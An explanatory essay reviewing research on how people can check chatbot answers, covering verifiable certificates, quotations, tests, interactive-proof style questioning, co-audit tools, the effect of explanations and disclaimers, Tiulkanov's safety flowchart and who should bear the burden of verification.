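Users can often make an answer easier to verify by changing what they ask for. If a chatbot answers a question about a long contract with just "yes", the user has to search the contract to check it. A user who also asks for the clause number can go straight to that clause.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) explains the idea with a maze, where an AI system judges whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. If the system only answers "yes", a person has to solve the maze, trust the system or ignore it. If the system also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this with NP problems, such as colouring a network of points with three colours so that no two linked points match. Such a colouring may be hard to find, but a person can check one by looking at each link once.

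The drawn path can show that the maze has a solution, but not that it has none, because another path may exist even if the drawn one crosses a wall. An answer of "no" needs a different certificate, such as an unbroken wall that separates the entrance from the exit. The right certificate also depends on the question. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them doesn't settle it. Fok and Weld expect that the shortest paths to all three would be enough, but a person who compares their lengths still has to trust that no shorter path exists.

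To support their theory, they compiled a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies in which people made decisions with an AI system's advice and an explanation. They judged that the explanation let people check the advice in five tasks: trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. People working with the AI system did better than either people or the system alone in all five, but in only three of the other 24: judging the sentiment of reviews, logical reasoning and classifying images. In those three, people also did better than either alone when they saw only the system's recommendation and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

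The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after they knew the results. The tasks also required only a single decision, such as yes or no, whereas a longer answer may need a certificate for each claim.

An AI system's accuracy matters even when its user can check answers perfectly. In one of their examples, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI system that is right 10% of the time. The person can tell whenever the system is right and otherwise solves the problem alone, which raises the success rate to just 82%. With a system that is right 60% of the time, the rate would be 92%.

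### What users can ask for

**Exact quotations.** A user can ask for the words that support each statement and where they appear in the source, then search for them and read the surrounding text. Quotations can settle only some questions. Fok and Weld note that one sentence from a trusted source can show that Einstein was born in Ulm, but a few words of praise from a film review don't show that the reviewer liked the film. The review in their example ends by calling the film terrible. Similarly, a quoted clause can settle how much notice a tenant must give, but no quotation can show that a lease has no renewal clause.

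Pointing to the evidence can also make people less careful. *HoT* (2025) describes a test in which highlights linked the facts in a question to the places where the answer used them. People checked these answers nearly 25% faster and recognised more of the right ones (84%, against 79% without highlights). But they caught fewer of the wrong ones, only about 55%.

Before asking a chatbot to write a program, a user can ask it for examples of what the program should do and correct any that are wrong. Someone who can't program still knows that a $50 order with a 10% voucher should cost $45, and may think to add an example with an expired voucher. Checking the examples can expose a misunderstanding that the chatbot would otherwise build into both the program and its tests. It doesn't reveal problems in cases the examples leave out, which will usually include attacks on the program's security.

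Users who ask a chatbot for a spreadsheet with working formulas can change the inputs and see whether the results make sense. For example, if they set a loan calculator's interest rate to zero, the monthly payment on $12,000 over 24 months should be exactly $500, and any other result means the spreadsheet has an error. Getting $500 doesn't show that the formula calculates interest the way the bank does.

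Users can ask a chatbot to list its assumptions and compare them with what they know about their own lives. A pension estimate may assume that the user will work until 67 without a break, and she can judge whether that is realistic. However, the list may leave out the assumption that matters most. The shop owner's chatbot could have listed several assumptions without mentioning that it had ignored the 100 orders still on their way.

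Users can ask a chatbot to break an answer into parts that they can check separately. For example, an answer about the cost of moving to another city can list rent, tax and travel, so that the user can look up each figure. The user still has to judge whether anything is missing and whether the parts support the conclusion. Checking only a few parts may not be enough. If an answer depends on ten parts, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time.

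Dividing the reasoning into parts doesn't necessarily help people find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six formats, some with a planted error. With plain step-by-step solutions, people located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct solutions. When the model had first divided the problem into smaller ones, they located 90.5% and raised false alarms on 20.8%. Yet more people chose this format than any other as the best for locating errors. Each person judged each format for errors only once, so the difference in false alarms comes from a small number of answers.

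For some claims in mathematics and programming, a chatbot can write a proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check each step. The user then doesn't have to trust the chatbot or follow the proof, but does have to understand the statement it proves. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative.

### A request before and after

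This example is adapted from *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026). An organiser uploads a file of speakers' availability and writes, "Make a timetable for our one-day conference with no clashes." The chatbot returns a timetable of 20 sessions in three rooms and says that nothing clashes. Any of the 190 pairs of sessions could put two events in one room, or one speaker in two rooms, at the same time.

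The organiser could instead write:

"Make a timetable with no clashes for our one-day conference. List each room's sessions in order of starting time. Then list everyone who appears more than once, with their sessions in order. For each session, give the rows of the availability file you used. State any assumptions."

In the room lists, the organiser only has to check that each session ends before the next one starts, which takes 17 comparisons. If four people appear twice, checking the second list takes four more. Under Garcia's name, a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 is listed directly above a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, so the overlap is easy to see. To check availability, the organiser has to go back to the file for each speaker in each session.

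The second list could be wrong too. If the chatbot leaves out Garcia's panel, the list won't show the clash. Searching the timetable for each speaker's name takes the organiser a little longer but is safer, because it doesn't rely on the chatbot's list. The stated assumptions may reveal another problem, such as the chatbot having assumed that speakers can change rooms in no time. None of these checks would reveal that the availability file is out of date.

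### Questions that produce evidence

In computer science, an interactive proof is a procedure in which a checker with limited resources questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. Zhang and colleagues adapt this to a person questioning a chatbot and work out when the answers justify accepting a claim.

Their guarantee is that a person can keep the risk of accepting a false claim below a chosen level, even if the chatbot gives deliberately misleading replies. The claim must be definitely true or false, and neither it nor the records behind it may change during the review. Each check that counts must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the chatbot replies, and the person must have a known minimum chance of carrying out each check correctly. The person must reject the claim after any failed check, and accept it only when enough checks have passed to reach a threshold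 set in advance. If the chatbot revises its answer, the review must start again.

To gather evidence about the timetable, the organiser first lists all the requirements, such as "Garcia's two sessions do not overlap". The organiser then picks one at random, asks the chatbot for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. A question such as "Why is the panel in the morning?" yields clarification that may suggest where to look next, but it doesn't test whether anything clashes. "Are you sure?" doesn't test this either, because nobody knows how likely the reply is to expose a clash.

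Questions prompted by suspicion can still be useful. If the organiser wonders about Garcia and finds the clash, that is enough to reject the timetable. If Garcia's sessions are fine, the clash may be somewhere the organiser didn't think to look.

Checking a timetable's requirements at random can take more work than going through the whole list. Suppose one of 100 requirements fails, and the organiser does each check correctly 90% of the time. Each random check then has a 0.9% chance of exposing the fault. The organiser would need 332 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting the faulty timetable below 5%, because 0.991³³² is just under 0.05. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and miss the fault about 1% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes are independent.

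Random checks work much better when each is likely to expose an error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers). A quick test with random numbers exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so if the person does the arithmetic correctly, a wrong product has at most about a 3% chance of passing five tests.

Extra checks also increase the risk of rejecting a correct answer. If the organiser has a 2% chance of wrongly seeing a clash in each of 20 checks, they will reject about a third of correct timetables.

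Nobody has yet tested the procedure with people. Zhang and colleagues simulated one AI model questioning another, but without prescribed checks. On a very difficult exam, one questioning model accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged, but only 25% of the right ones. So questioning a chatbot at length does not necessarily check its answer.

### Tools for double-checking

Software can do some of this work for users. In *Co-audit*, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "co-audit tools" for software that helps people double-check AI output. They also described research on such tools for spreadsheet calculations.

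Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested three tools on 125 students. Each student judged ten solutions to school mathematics problems, nine of which contained an error. Some saw plain text. Others saw an interactive version that kept the problem beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour in both. Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with plain text, and between 80.6% and 85.6% with the tools.

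That measure is poor here because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. Students' success at finding the faulty step is more informative. They identified it 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% with the best tool, which drew the solution as a diagram. They were also slightly faster with the tools, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often students mistake correct solutions for wrong ones.

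These results seem more favourable to structured formats than those of Lim and colleagues. One possible reason is that the interactive tools made it easier to compare each step with the original problem, whereas the formats Lim and colleagues tested mainly changed how the model organised its reasoning.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that checks a chatbot's plans against the user's own rules. In one scenario, a counsellor has to take three relatives to another room one at a time, without leaving either of two hostile pairs alone together. The tool turns the request into formal rules and translates them back into plain language for the user to correct. A program called a model checker then tests the chatbot's plan and reports any rules it breaks. The user still has to make sure the rules are right, but no longer has to trace every move.

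Twelve people tried the tool and rated it more useful than versions with some or all of these features removed. When they couldn't correct the rules, five gave up after at most two attempts because the tool had misunderstood their request. The study measured what people thought of the tool, not how many faulty plans they caught.

### Explanations that persuade

The main objection to asking for more than a bare answer is that a plausible explanation can increase users' trust without giving them anything to check. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 online workers check claims using either a language model's explanations or a search engine. The workers relied too much on the explanations that were wrong. The researchers concluded that a model's explanations may be no substitute for reading the source passages, especially when the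 stakes are high.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who had no practical way to check the answers they were given. They gave secondary-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems along with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. The table shows results for three of their five groups, each with 25 people.

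| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The argument in favour made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The increase was larger for right answers, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong was slightly lower, at 43.9% compared with 47.3% when people saw only the answer. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. The results give some support to asking for the case against an answer when there is nothing to check it against.

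The objection applies to explanations, but a certificate is different because the user can check it against something outside the chatbot. The participants in this experiment had only the model's word for each argument. A user can compare a quotation with its source, run a test or trace a path through a maze. The certificate also doesn't need to show how the chatbot found the answer. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is valid even if the system drew it after guessing that one existed.

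In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this distinction. They rewrote models' explanations and measured how well readers could then tell right answers from wrong ones. Numbered steps, simpler wording and a more professional style didn't reliably help. Marking the claims that a stronger model had judged doubtful did help with factual questions, and pointing out where other attempts at the same problem disagreed helped with mathematics. Most of the readers were AI models, but a study with 19 students found that the original explanations didn't improve their judgement either.

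Users can ask the same question in several new chats and look for conflicts, though agreement doesn't prove the answers right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that showing accurate sources and highlighting inconsistencies are promising ways to help people decide when to rely on a chatbot.

An explanation can expose an error if it contains a step the user knows is false. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) concludes that a model's stated reasoning is better for identifying unreliable answers than for confirming correct ones. But a right answer can come with a faulty explanation, so a user who finds a fault may have to solve the problem alone.

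The objection does apply to certificates that nobody checks. Citations can raise trust even when readers don't open them, and a list of quotations or passed tests may have the same effect. An organiser who asks for the room lists but never reads them won't notice if Garcia is booked for two sessions at once.

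## What failure guidance should tell users

The guidance most people see is a single line near the box where they type. ChatGPT's version is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info," which Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. The same line applies to every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check, and it doesn't explain how to check them. Chatbots now attach fewer such disclaimers to medical advice, according to EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*.

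### Advice from companies and universities

Company help pages go further. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists typical errors, including wrong dates and definitions, invented quotations and references, and overconfident answers to complex questions. It advises people to always verify quotes, data, technical information and references. It gives no error rates, and it doesn't explain how to verify anything beyond opening the links in an answer. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* warns that Claude's answers can look correct but be very mistaken, and that users shouldn't rely on Claude as their only source.

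OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* is the most specific of these pages. It explains that made-up answers are more likely when a question is ambiguous, very specific or about recent events, and tells teenagers to read the linked sources to see whether they support the answer. In one of its hypothetical errors, a chatbot wrongly names the TikTok star Charli D'Amelio as the person who started a trend. Most readers wouldn't notice the error, but they could look it up. In another, the chatbot says that two hours of flashcards a night guarantee top grades for everyone, which readers can doubt without looking anything up.

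Some of the guide's advice is weaker. OpenAI writes that AI models are very good at explaining what they did wrong. Of the two steps it suggests, asking ChatGPT "Are you sure?" and then verifying the details elsewhere, only the second is a real check.

Anthropic gives developers more practical advice than its help page gives users. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends telling Claude it can say "I don't know", grounding its answers in direct quotations and verifying claims with citations. Anyone can use these techniques in an ordinary chat. Anthropic also has a tutorial for users, *Why do AI models hallucinate?*, with tactics for spotting made-up answers.

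The law mostly deals with disclosing the use of AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) discuss in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to make AI-generated content identifiable. Users who know from these disclosures that a machine wrote an answer still have to find out whether it is right.

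### Tiulkanov's flowchart

Universities have had advice about verification almost since ChatGPT's release. In January 2023 Aleksandr Tiulkanov, a lawyer who works on AI and data policy, drew a flowchart called "Is it safe to use ChatGPT for your task?" UNESCO reprinted it in a guide for universities that year, and several universities still have it on their websites. Australian Catholic University writes out the steps in ACU's *AI basics*. Slightly shortened, they are:

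1. Does it matter if the output is true? If not, ChatGPT is safe to use.
2. If it does matter, do you have the expertise to verify that the output is accurate? If not, ChatGPT is unsafe to use.
3. If you have the expertise, are you able and willing to take full responsibility for any inaccuracies you miss? If not, it is unsafe.
4. If you are, you can use ChatGPT, but be sure to verify every word and sentence.

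The flowchart is close to the strong form of the claim because it requires users to consider whether they can verify ChatGPT's output, but not how often ChatGPT is wrong.

Peter Purgathofer, an Austrian computer scientist, objected within weeks that the flowchart's opening question treats every output as either true or false. That works for the height of the Eiffel Tower, but not for a song ChatGPT had written in the style of Nick Cave, which Cave strongly disliked. Purgathofer wrote that the song is neither right nor wrong and probably just bad. He also doubted that anyone can take full responsibility for a chatbot's text, and thought "safe" should cover what happens to the private information people type in.

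Tiulkanov could answer that his flowchart allows a song because truth doesn't matter for one. The objection is stronger for answers that mix facts with judgement. Advice on whether to take a job in another city may contain correct rents and tax rates and still be bad. No single answer to the flowchart's opening question, about whether truth matters, fits all of that advice.

The question about expertise also allows only a yes or no answer. The shop owner who couldn't read Python could still catch the error in the delivery times because she knew how many orders there were. Anyone can search a document for a quotation. Expertise doesn't guarantee a good check either, since the programmers approved half of the incorrect assertions.

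Few people will verify every word. Doing so could take a quarter of an hour for one of Google's health overviews, and for a summary of a lease it means reading the lease. The flowchart doesn't help users choose which sentences to check instead. Even someone who verified every word could still miss a clause that the summary left out.

The flowchart's largest gap is that it omits the effort of checking, the size of the possible loss and the error rate. It gives a traveller who reads no Vietnamese the verdict "unsafe" for a translated menu as well as for a translated dosage. The verdict would be the same whether translations were wrong half the time or once in 10,000 times.

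Some universities have adapted the flowchart. The University of Regensburg's *The responsible Use of Generative AI* sorts tasks into three areas. Staff and students may use AI "uncritically" where errors have no serious consequences, for example to brainstorm or produce a first translation. They may use it with reservations where they can check the results and answer for them, for example to get an overview of an article or simplify code. They should avoid it where nobody checks the results independently, as in automatic grading. Regensburg considers the consequences of an error, so it can allow a first translation by someone unable to check it, which Tiulkanov's flowchart would rule out.

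UA Data7, a data science group at the University of Arizona, made a less helpful change by removing the instruction to verify the output. In its version, anyone who can verify the output and understands their responsibility for errors reaches "Safe to use GPT", whether or not they check it. Royal Roads University keeps the original and adds a note that it doesn't cover all the risks.

### Which messages people like

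Kelley and colleagues tested possible messages in the survey behind *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Respondents read several explanations like those a company might publish in a blog post, and some shorter statements like those shown beside a chatbot's answer. They used one highlighter to mark words they liked or found helpful, and another for words they disliked or found unhelpful.

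People preferred phrases that told them to do something, such as "double-check for accuracy" or "verify results". They gave lower ratings to general warnings that AI makes mistakes or can be inaccurate, and particularly disliked text about inconsistent answers. Many may have found the warnings unhelpful because they already knew this. In the same survey, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and users were about as aware of this as non-users. Kelley and colleagues advise companies to give clear instructions for checking and not to repeat a vague warning with every answer, although new users may need more reminders.

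The exercise measured what people like, which may differ from what helps them. Respondents also liked being told that AI is "constantly improving" and that companies test it rigorously. Neither statement helps anyone catch an error, and both could make people check less. The fact they liked least was that answers can be inconsistent, but it is useful because it explains why a chatbot that was right yesterday may be wrong today. Three of the five researchers work for Google, which has reasons to prefer reassuring messages.

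The researchers then asked what else people wanted to know. Many wanted nothing more. Others asked how they should check answers. One person felt that having to check defeats the purpose of AI and wanted quick, easy ways to do it. But people also asked how often AI is wrong, what percentage of errors to expect and which kinds of answers are more reliable.

Those requests are evidence against the strong form of the claim, which would leave such questions unanswered. They are weak evidence, because the researchers don't report how many people made them, and people may want figures they would then misread. But the questions are sensible, because knowing the error rate helps users decide whether a check is worth the time. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed would have used a chatbot's stated confidence this way, to judge "how much research I should put in myself".

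In their survey, 1,000 users rated how important it would be to know when a chatbot isn't confident. Ratings were highest for health (79%), legal matters (77%) and financial planning (72%), compared with 59% for everyday questions and 42% for role-playing and games. Mistakes about health, law and money can do serious harm, and many people lack the knowledge to check the answers themselves.

### What warnings and training change

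Kıyak and colleagues tested ChatGPT's disclaimer on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three deliberately ambiguous cases, which included signs of two conditions, and chose one condition as the diagnosis. After each choice, the student read an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could then switch. Half of the students saw the disclaimer prominently displayed.

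The students switched in 15.9% of cases with the disclaimer and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no difference, with an uncertainty range of 0.46 to 2.59, which is wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier experiments of this kind, so there was little trust for the disclaimer to reduce. Because both diagnoses were defensible, the trial couldn't show whether a warning helps people catch errors.

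Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 experiments and field studies of how people use AI advice, and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the experiments, by Spearing and colleagues, discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements. In another, Jessica Bo and colleagues gave 400 people AI advice on logic questions and numerical estimates. They tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in some versions of the task, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad, and some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

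A general warning can make people reject right answers along with wrong ones. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong, and a warning makes a user reject a fifth of all answers at random. On average, the user avoids two errors but also rejects 18 right answers. Guidance does better only if it makes the user more suspicious of the wrong answers than the right ones, or leads to a check that can tell them apart.

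As McVerry reported, the warning icon in Liao and Sundar's health experiment didn't reduce trust either. The verification button did better, but people who clicked it may already have been more sceptical.

Training doesn't fully protect users from chatbot errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in ChatGPT's suggestions, and this group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether it helped.

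The most promising results in Blanchard's review came from telling people where an AI system tends to fail. In the 2023 study of behaviour descriptions, this helped people detect errors and decide when to rely on the AI, across three kinds of task. Such descriptions are a form of accuracy guidance, so these results partly support the approach that the strong form would abandon. But the systems in that study gave a single verdict on each case, and it is harder to describe in advance which sentences of a long answer will be wrong.

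Warren and colleagues came closest to comparing the two kinds of guidance, in an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person saw a picture of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine, with a confidence rating, source icons, both or neither. The wrong answers included watering a snake plant every day and a physics solution that multiplied two numbers instead of dividing them. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people gave the right answers an average of 3.78 and the wrong ones 3.63. Answers labelled high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those labelled low-confidence 3.62. The researchers had assigned these labels regardless of whether the answer was right, yet the difference between high and low confidence was 0.15 points, the same as the difference between right and wrong answers.

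People trusted answers with source icons slightly more than answers with a confidence percentage. The standardised difference was 0.16, which researchers usually consider small. But participants saw a static picture and couldn't open the sources, so the experiment doesn't show whether sources they could open would have led them to check the answers or catch more errors.

No published experiment seems to have told one group a chatbot's error rates and another how to check its answers, then compared how many errors each group accepted. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that even varied the kind of content within one experiment to see whether people check riskier kinds more closely.

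Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give a third group both kinds of guidance and a fourth group neither, let everyone use the web, and measure how many errors people accepted, how many right answers they rejected and how long they took. They would need about 385 wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors accepted from 50% to 40%. They would need more if each person judged several wrong answers.

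### Accuracy guidance and verifiability guidance compared

| | Accuracy guidance | Verifiability guidance |
|---|---|---|
| How long it stays true | Often only until the next model | Usually years, unless the check itself stops working |
| Fit to the individual user | An average over other people's questions | Depends on the user's own tools and knowledge, which users may overrate |
| Work for the user | Little, once someone has measured the rate | Minutes or hours for each answer |
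| When there is no check | Helps the user decide whether to rely on the answer | Only tells the user that they can't check it |

Accuracy figures can go out of date within two years, as happened when open models caught up with commercial ones at avoiding invented package names. Users can check what a lease summary says about renewal by searching the lease for the word "renewal", whichever model wrote the summary.

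Checks can stop working too, for instance when attackers register package names that chatbots have invented, or when Google Scholar lists papers that don't exist. Guidance about checking therefore needs occasional revision, though not with every new model.

A published accuracy figure may also lead users to trust a chatbot too much, because their own results may be far less accurate. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. On their own, the language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did no better than people who used their usual sources. The models in that trial are now old, but the problem isn't limited to them, because a patient may leave out relevant facts that a test would include, or misunderstand the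 reply.

Guidance about checking suits different users because each applies it to their own case. But it depends on users knowing how good their checks are, and the evidence on overconfidence makes that doubtful. The guidance can partly correct for this by stating what each check misses. For example, a programmer who reads that tests reveal little about security has a reason not to assume that code is secure because it passes them.

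The form of help also matters, and its effect can vary by task. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people judge facts that an AI tool had extracted from documents, with the help of the full document, selected passages or an AI-written explanation. People given explanations judged quickly but were less likely to detect errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), by contrast, explanations helped most on logic questions from the American law school admission test. People who had them accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones.

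This may be because a logic question contains everything needed to test an explanation, whereas checking whether a fact came from a document requires the document. General advice to "ask for an explanation" would therefore help people with the logic questions but make their fact-checking worse. Even with the best support, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's logic errors.

### Model guidance by kind of answer

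Guidance can combine the two approaches by telling users how to check each kind of answer and, where checking isn't enough, how accurate chatbots tend to be on that kind. The table is a draft.

| Kind of answer | What a wrong answer can look like | Cheapest decisive check | What the check misses | If you can't check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A normal-looking reference to a source that doesn't exist or says something else | Open the source and find the quoted words, figure or passage | Later corrections and sources that disagree | Don't cite it. For background only, look for figures on how often citations on this subject support the answer |
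| Code | A program that runs but fails on unusual inputs or lets attackers in | Run it on examples whose right results you know, including odd ones | Cases you didn't try, and most security holes | Look for tests of how often such code is faulty. Have someone review anything that handles passwords, money or private data |
| Calculations | A plausible number from the wrong rows, units or formula | Compare the row count and one total with figures you know, and work out a small case by hand | Assumptions that affect neither the total nor the small case | Look for error rates on similar problems, and allow for a mistake before you commit money |
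| Summaries | True sentences that leave out something important, or a finding made stronger than it was | Find the passage behind each statement you plan to act on, and search for terms you would expect | Omissions you didn't think to search for | Look for figures on how often such summaries omit or overstate things. Read the original if a lot depends on it |
| Advice | Sensible-sounding text with one wrong fact or a missing option | Look up the fact that would change your decision | Whether the judgement is good, and options nobody mentioned | If little is at stake, go by the chatbot's record on such questions. If a lot is, ask someone qualified |

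These checks are decisive in one direction only, since they can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right.

The last column needs accuracy figures that ordinary people can use. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed understood confidence percentages in different ways. A count is harder to misread, for example, "In October we asked this model 400 questions about leases, and 28 answers contained a mistake that could cost the tenant money." This example gives the model, the date, the kind of question and what counted as an error.

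Suppose a tenant can't follow the legal language well enough to check a chatbot's answer herself. An adviser would charge $50 to look at it, and without the invented 7% error rate, she could only guess whether to pay. If a mistake would cost her $300, the average loss is $21, so the adviser isn't worth the fee. If it would cost $2,000, the average loss is $140, and the adviser is worth paying if they catch more than about 36% of such mistakes.

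A chatbot could show only the advice that fits its answer, so that users don't have to read the whole table each time. A reply with quotations, for example, could include the line "Search the source for these words before you rely on them." This follows the preference Kelley and colleagues found for instructions over warnings. It also prompts people when they need it, since, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, people seldom stop to ask whether a statement is true unless something makes them. But nobody has shown that this leads users to accept fewer errors, and if a specific line appears under every answer, they may learn to ignore it as easily as a general one.

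### Whether users should carry the burden

One objection is that users shouldn't have to make up for a product's faults. In *ChatGPT confidently provides unverified procedural information*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that telling people to verify answers relies on them to recognise when ChatGPT might be making something up, which they often can't do. Kelley and colleagues are also wary of putting too much of the burden on users.

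The burden of checking falls unevenly on users. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it because they were more likely to see it as magical. The people least able to catch errors may therefore be the least inclined to look for them. Advice about checking is likely to help those who already have the knowledge and time to follow it, such as the teachers at well-equipped private schools.

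The objection is strongest for checks that a company could automate. If a million users each spend a minute looking up one reference, together they spend almost 17,000 hours. A developer can build the lookup into the chatbot once, and then users need no advice on checking whether a source exists. The same applies to package names and to arithmetic, which current chatbots already use a program to do. Companies can also have a person review some answers before customers see them, or have the chatbot draw its answers from documents the company has verified.

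Users will still have to do some of the checking, because some answers can only be checked against what they alone know. Only the organiser knows which availability file is current, and only the person planning a pension knows whether she means to work until 67. Even an improved chatbot would lack these facts unless the user provided them. It is fair to ask users for this kind of check in guidance, but less fair to ask them to find invented references that software could have caught.

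In court, a disclaimer or the chance to check a chatbot's answer doesn't settle who is responsible for an error. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the customer could have found the correct information elsewhere on the same website. The tribunal also rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. But lawyers who file cases invented by a chatbot can't pass the blame to its maker, because verifying what they file is part of their job.

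A company can also undermine its own guidance. Blanchard and colleagues note that organisations that post disclaimers often advertise the same systems as reliable, which encourages people to treat the answers as already checked. DoNotPay, an American company, marketed its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, finalised an order requiring the company to pay $193,000.

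The Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source* quotes Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, as saying that OpenAI will tell users to double-check answers until ChatGPT is provably more reliable than a human expert "across all domains". By that standard, users would have to double-check the capital of France as long as ChatGPT remained worse than experts at tax law. Giving this advice takes OpenAI almost no effort, but following it takes users time. OpenAI could instead withdraw the advice one subject at a time, as it publishes tests showing that errors in that subject have become too rare to be worth looking for.
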